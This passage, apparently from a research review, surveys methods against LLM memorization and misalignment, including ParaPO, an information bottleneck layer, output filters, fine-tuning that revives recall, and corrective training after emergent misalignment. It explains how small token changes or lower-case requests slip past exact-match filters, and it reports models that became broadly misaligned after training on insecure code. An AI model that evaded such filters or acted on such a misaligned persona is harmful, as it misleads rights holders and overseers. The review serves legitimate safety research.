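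Chen and colleagues had targeted unlearning at the same collection the test books came from. It almost eliminated copying from those books but changed little elsewhere. ParaPO reduced all three kinds of copying without training on those books. ParaPO worked much less well with randomly chosen passages instead of memorized ones, leaving the book score at 12.6.

ParaPO's main drawback is that training the model against recitation almost destroyed its ability to supply the opening of a public-domain book or poem on request. The last column shows how often the model could do this. The model also lost about 3 to 5 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

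To preserve the model's ability to quote, Chen and colleagues trained a version to copy under one system prompt and paraphrase under another. They started with Tülu 3 8B, a post-trained version of Llama, and taught it both behaviors by reversing the preference in about half the pairs. They also mixed in ordinary preference data. With copying allowed, the model recalled 27.5% of requested texts, down slightly from 28.0% before training. With copying discouraged, its score for copying web text fell from 19.9 to 7.6, but its score on one instruction-following test also fell, from 32.8 to 23.9. Telling the original Tülu model not to copy reduced its web-copying score only to 16.0.

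Because a change of system prompt brings the text back, the weights must still contain it. ParaPO also seems to suppress mainly long matches. It reduced the share of 11-word strings that matched The Pile but hardly changed the share of five-word strings that did. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model starts copying and then diverges from the text after a long stretch.

### A compressing layer in a finished model

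In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) left the model's original weights unchanged and added a layer just before the step that turns its internal state into token probabilities. During training, the layer adds noise and is penalized for passing on detailed information. This is meant to keep general meaning while removing the detail the model needs to recite memorized text.

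They divided books into overlapping windows of 100 tokens and counted those whose ending the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing from the beginning. As a control, they trained an ordinary layer in the same position. These are the counts for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Book | Original model | With an ordinary layer | With the bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
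| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

For the first two books, most of the drop came from adding a new layer of any kind, but the bottleneck always reduced copying further. Copying of *Crime and Punishment* fell by a third in Llama but by 80% in Qwen3 8B.

The counts depend heavily on how much of each window the tester supplies as the prompt. For *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, the original Llama model could complete 320 windows when the prompt was 80 tokens and the ending was 20. With 50 tokens in each part, it could complete 15, and the bottleneck reduced that number to one. A 20-token ending is easier to guess, so the larger counts probably include some text that the model had not memorized.

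The bottleneck lowered Llama's score on a broad knowledge test from 64.0 to 59.8, though the ordinary layer lowered it almost as much, to 60.0. Qwen3 8B's scores hardly changed. Both models generated text 9% to 10% more slowly. El Zein and colleagues say the method makes memorized text harder to extract without removing it from the weights. Anyone who can download the model can delete the extra layer and restore the original, so the method is best suited to models that a developer runs on its own servers.

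### Filters on the output

Output filters block text that a model produces, without changing the model itself. Hartmann and colleagues describe a proposal that stores strings from the training data in a Bloom filter. If the model's output completes a stored string, the software makes the model choose different tokens until nothing matches. One entry blocks every exact copy of a string, no matter how often the string appeared in the training data. The filter also blocks quotations that a user has good reason to request, unless the developer makes exceptions.

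Near-verbatim text gets through an exact-match filter because a small difference breaks the match. If the filter looks for strings of 50 tokens, the model can change one token in every 50 and still reproduce 98% of a passage. This may happen without anyone trying to evade the filter, since the filter rejects only the token that completes a match and the model can then return to the memorized text. Hartmann and colleagues also note that differences in spacing or a request for all lower-case letters can defeat exact matching. A filter that tolerated small differences would catch more, but it would need more computing and block more harmless text.

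Exact matching can miss a lot of copied text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) searched two large web datasets for the longest passages that models had reproduced from books. With exact matching, about 90% of the passages longer than 150 words seemed absent. When the search ignored capitals and punctuation, that share fell to about 13%. A filter built from exact strings in those datasets would therefore have missed most of these passages.

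A stricter approach, near access-freeness, limits how far a model's output probabilities can differ from those of a model that never trained on a given work. Hartmann and colleagues point out that, like differential privacy, it requires the developer to know how many documents contain the work. It could also prevent the model from answering questions about a book's plot. Because it restricts only the output, someone with access to the weights might still find the memorized text.

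### Recall that returns after fine-tuning

Post-training alone makes models reproduce less of their training text. In Chen and colleagues' tests, turning Llama 3.1 8B into Tülu 3 reduced its book-copying score from 16.0 to 1.2. The model may have lost the text or only stopped producing it.

Liu and colleagues found strong evidence that much of the text remains in the models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a task like a commercial writing assistant's, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data, using prompts that described scenes without quoting them. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output matched an average of 7.4% of each book. After the three models were fine-tuned on one novelist's work, their output matched an average of 48.5% of each book by other authors, and more than 85% of some books.

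These percentages overstate how much continuous text the models recited, because Liu and colleagues drew 100 outputs for each scene and counted any match of at least five words. Matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the matched text, and those of 50 words or more only 5.6%. Long matches still covered much of some books. GPT-4o, for example, produced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in strings of at least 50 words.

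Fine-tuning could not have taught the models books that weren't in its data, so they must have memorized that text earlier. Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels recited about as much of the one book tested as models fine-tuned on a modern author's work, while models fine-tuned on machine-written stories recited very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text similar to the pretraining data restores a model's ability to recite what it memorized from that data. A customer who fine-tunes a model to write better fiction could therefore unintentionally make it recite memorized text again.

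Llama 3.1 405B offers the clearest comparison because its developer released versions from before and after post-training. The base model's output matched up to 92.0% of a book. Post-training lowered this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Post-training had therefore suppressed most of the recall without removing the memory. The scores after fine-tuning were still below the base model's highest score, so post-training may have erased some text, or fine-tuning may not have revived everything that remained.

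To show that a fix has removed a passage from a model, researchers would need to find that the model takes about as long to relearn to recite the passage as a model that never saw it takes to learn it. None of the tests of unlearning, ParaPO or the bottleneck described above included this comparison. Skipping tokens during training avoids part of the problem because the model never learns the skipped tokens in that context, but it still learns the rest of the passage.

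The difference between removal and suppression also matters in court. Liu and colleagues note that a May 2025 US Copyright Office report treated effective limits on output as a reason to count the amount copied less heavily against fair use. That argument is weaker if ordinary fine-tuning defeats those limits.

### Reversing a trained behaviour

Short fine-tuning can also suppress bad behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began with a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%, or one ambiguous answer. Training for the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

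After the two corrections, the model trained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from another subject mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading, but don't remove it from the original task. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The researchers also caution that other forms of misalignment may be harder to correct.

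Their study of the model's internal activity may explain why so few examples could be enough. They identified a pattern associated with morally questionable characters that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The bad examples may therefore have strengthened a character the model had learned in pretraining, and a short correction could weaken it again without removing it.

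The same pattern can reveal a problem that tests of behaviour miss. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the pattern was already more active, but the measured misalignment rate was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% to 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject. A misalignment rate near zero therefore doesn't show that a correction has removed the cause.

*An Emergent Mirage* casts further doubt on how complete such a recovery is. A superficial difference in answer length distorted its first results. The researchers had trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on much longer safe answers, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to realign after 40 safe examples and then resisted the second round of risky advice. When the researchers made the answer lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again.

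According to the paper's abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared once response lengths matched. The detailed results support a narrower conclusion. The model still realigned soon after safe training began, but the recovery no longer protected it from more bad examples. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings, because they measured how quickly the model recovered, not whether it would resist further bad training. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one kind of advice, so it can't show how much response length affected other studies.

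### How long good behaviour lasts

Later training can also erase good behaviour, even if the new data is harmless. When de la Fuente and Conmy gave the two models from *Model Spec Midtraining* further harmless training, both became more misaligned, although the one that had first trained on spec documents kept much more of its improvement. Both also recovered accuracy on science questions that they had lost during alignment training, so a developer who checked only ability would have seen an improvement.

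The order of training mattered too. Mixing the model's own answers into alignment fine-tuning had preserved both accuracy and good behaviour. When de la Fuente and Conmy added such answers only afterwards, accuracy recovered but the good behaviour weakened. Answers to the same prompts from a different model didn't restore accuracy, although misalignment stayed close to zero. The accuracy benefit therefore seems to depend on training the model on its own way of answering, not just on adding harmless examples.

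The behaviour also lasted better after mixed training than after alignment fine-tuning alone. These comparisons used only a few training runs. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the advantage would remain after reinforcement learning aimed at improving other skills.

### The fixes compared

The table lists both changes to the data and fixes applied later. The studies used different models and measures, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

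| Method | Study | Target | Measured effect | Cost | Durability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduplication | Lee and colleagues | Recitation of repeated text | Copied share of output fell 6- to 14-fold | A new training run; removing too much can lower quality | Built into training, but missed near-duplicates can still cause memorization |
| Filtering out a topic | O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous knowledge | Scores fell to about chance | 8% to 9% of documents | Withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but not relevant text in the prompt |
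| Adding good examples to pretraining | Tice and colleagues | Misaligned choices | 45% to 9% | 2 to 4 points on general tests | 13% after post-training; no protection against narrow bad fine-tuning |
| Skipping 2% of tokens | Xu and colleagues | Recitation of long passages | Overlap fell from above 0.95 to below 0.4 after 128 exposures | No clear loss on benchmarks | Model never trains on the skipped tokens in exact copies; near-duplicates may fill the gaps |
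| Differentially private training | Sinha and colleagues | Influence of any one sequence | No memorization detected | 11% instead of 40% on trivia questions | Later training can't undo the guarantee, but it weakens with each copy |
| Unlearning | Chen and colleagues | Listed books | Copying score fell from 15.6 to 0.4 or less | Recall of requested texts fell from 26.5 to 17.0 | Not tested against later fine-tuning |
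| ParaPO | Chen and colleagues | Recitation in general | Book copying fell from 15.6 to 1.6, web copying from 33.4 to 21.6 | 3 to 5 points of ability; most recall of requested texts | Memory remains; in one version, a system prompt restores copying |
| Information bottleneck | El Zein and colleagues | Recitation of books | 33% to 97% fewer extractable windows in four books (Llama) | Up to 4 points on knowledge tests; output 9% to 10% slower | Lasts only while the layer is in place |
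| Exact-match output filter | Hartmann and colleagues | Exact strings | Blocks stored strings but passes altered ones | Also blocks some legitimate quotations | Lasts only while the filter is in place |
| Short corrective fine-tuning | Wang and colleagues | Emergent misalignment | Reduced to 0.1% to 0.5% | About 120 good examples | More bad examples can reverse it, as *An Emergent Mirage* found in another model |
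| Documents explaining principles, then fine-tuning | Li and colleagues | Misaligned actions by agents | 54% to 7% (Qwen3-32B) | Less accurate on science questions unless training includes the model's own answers | Lost up to 39% of the effect in later harmless training, compared with 88% without the documents |
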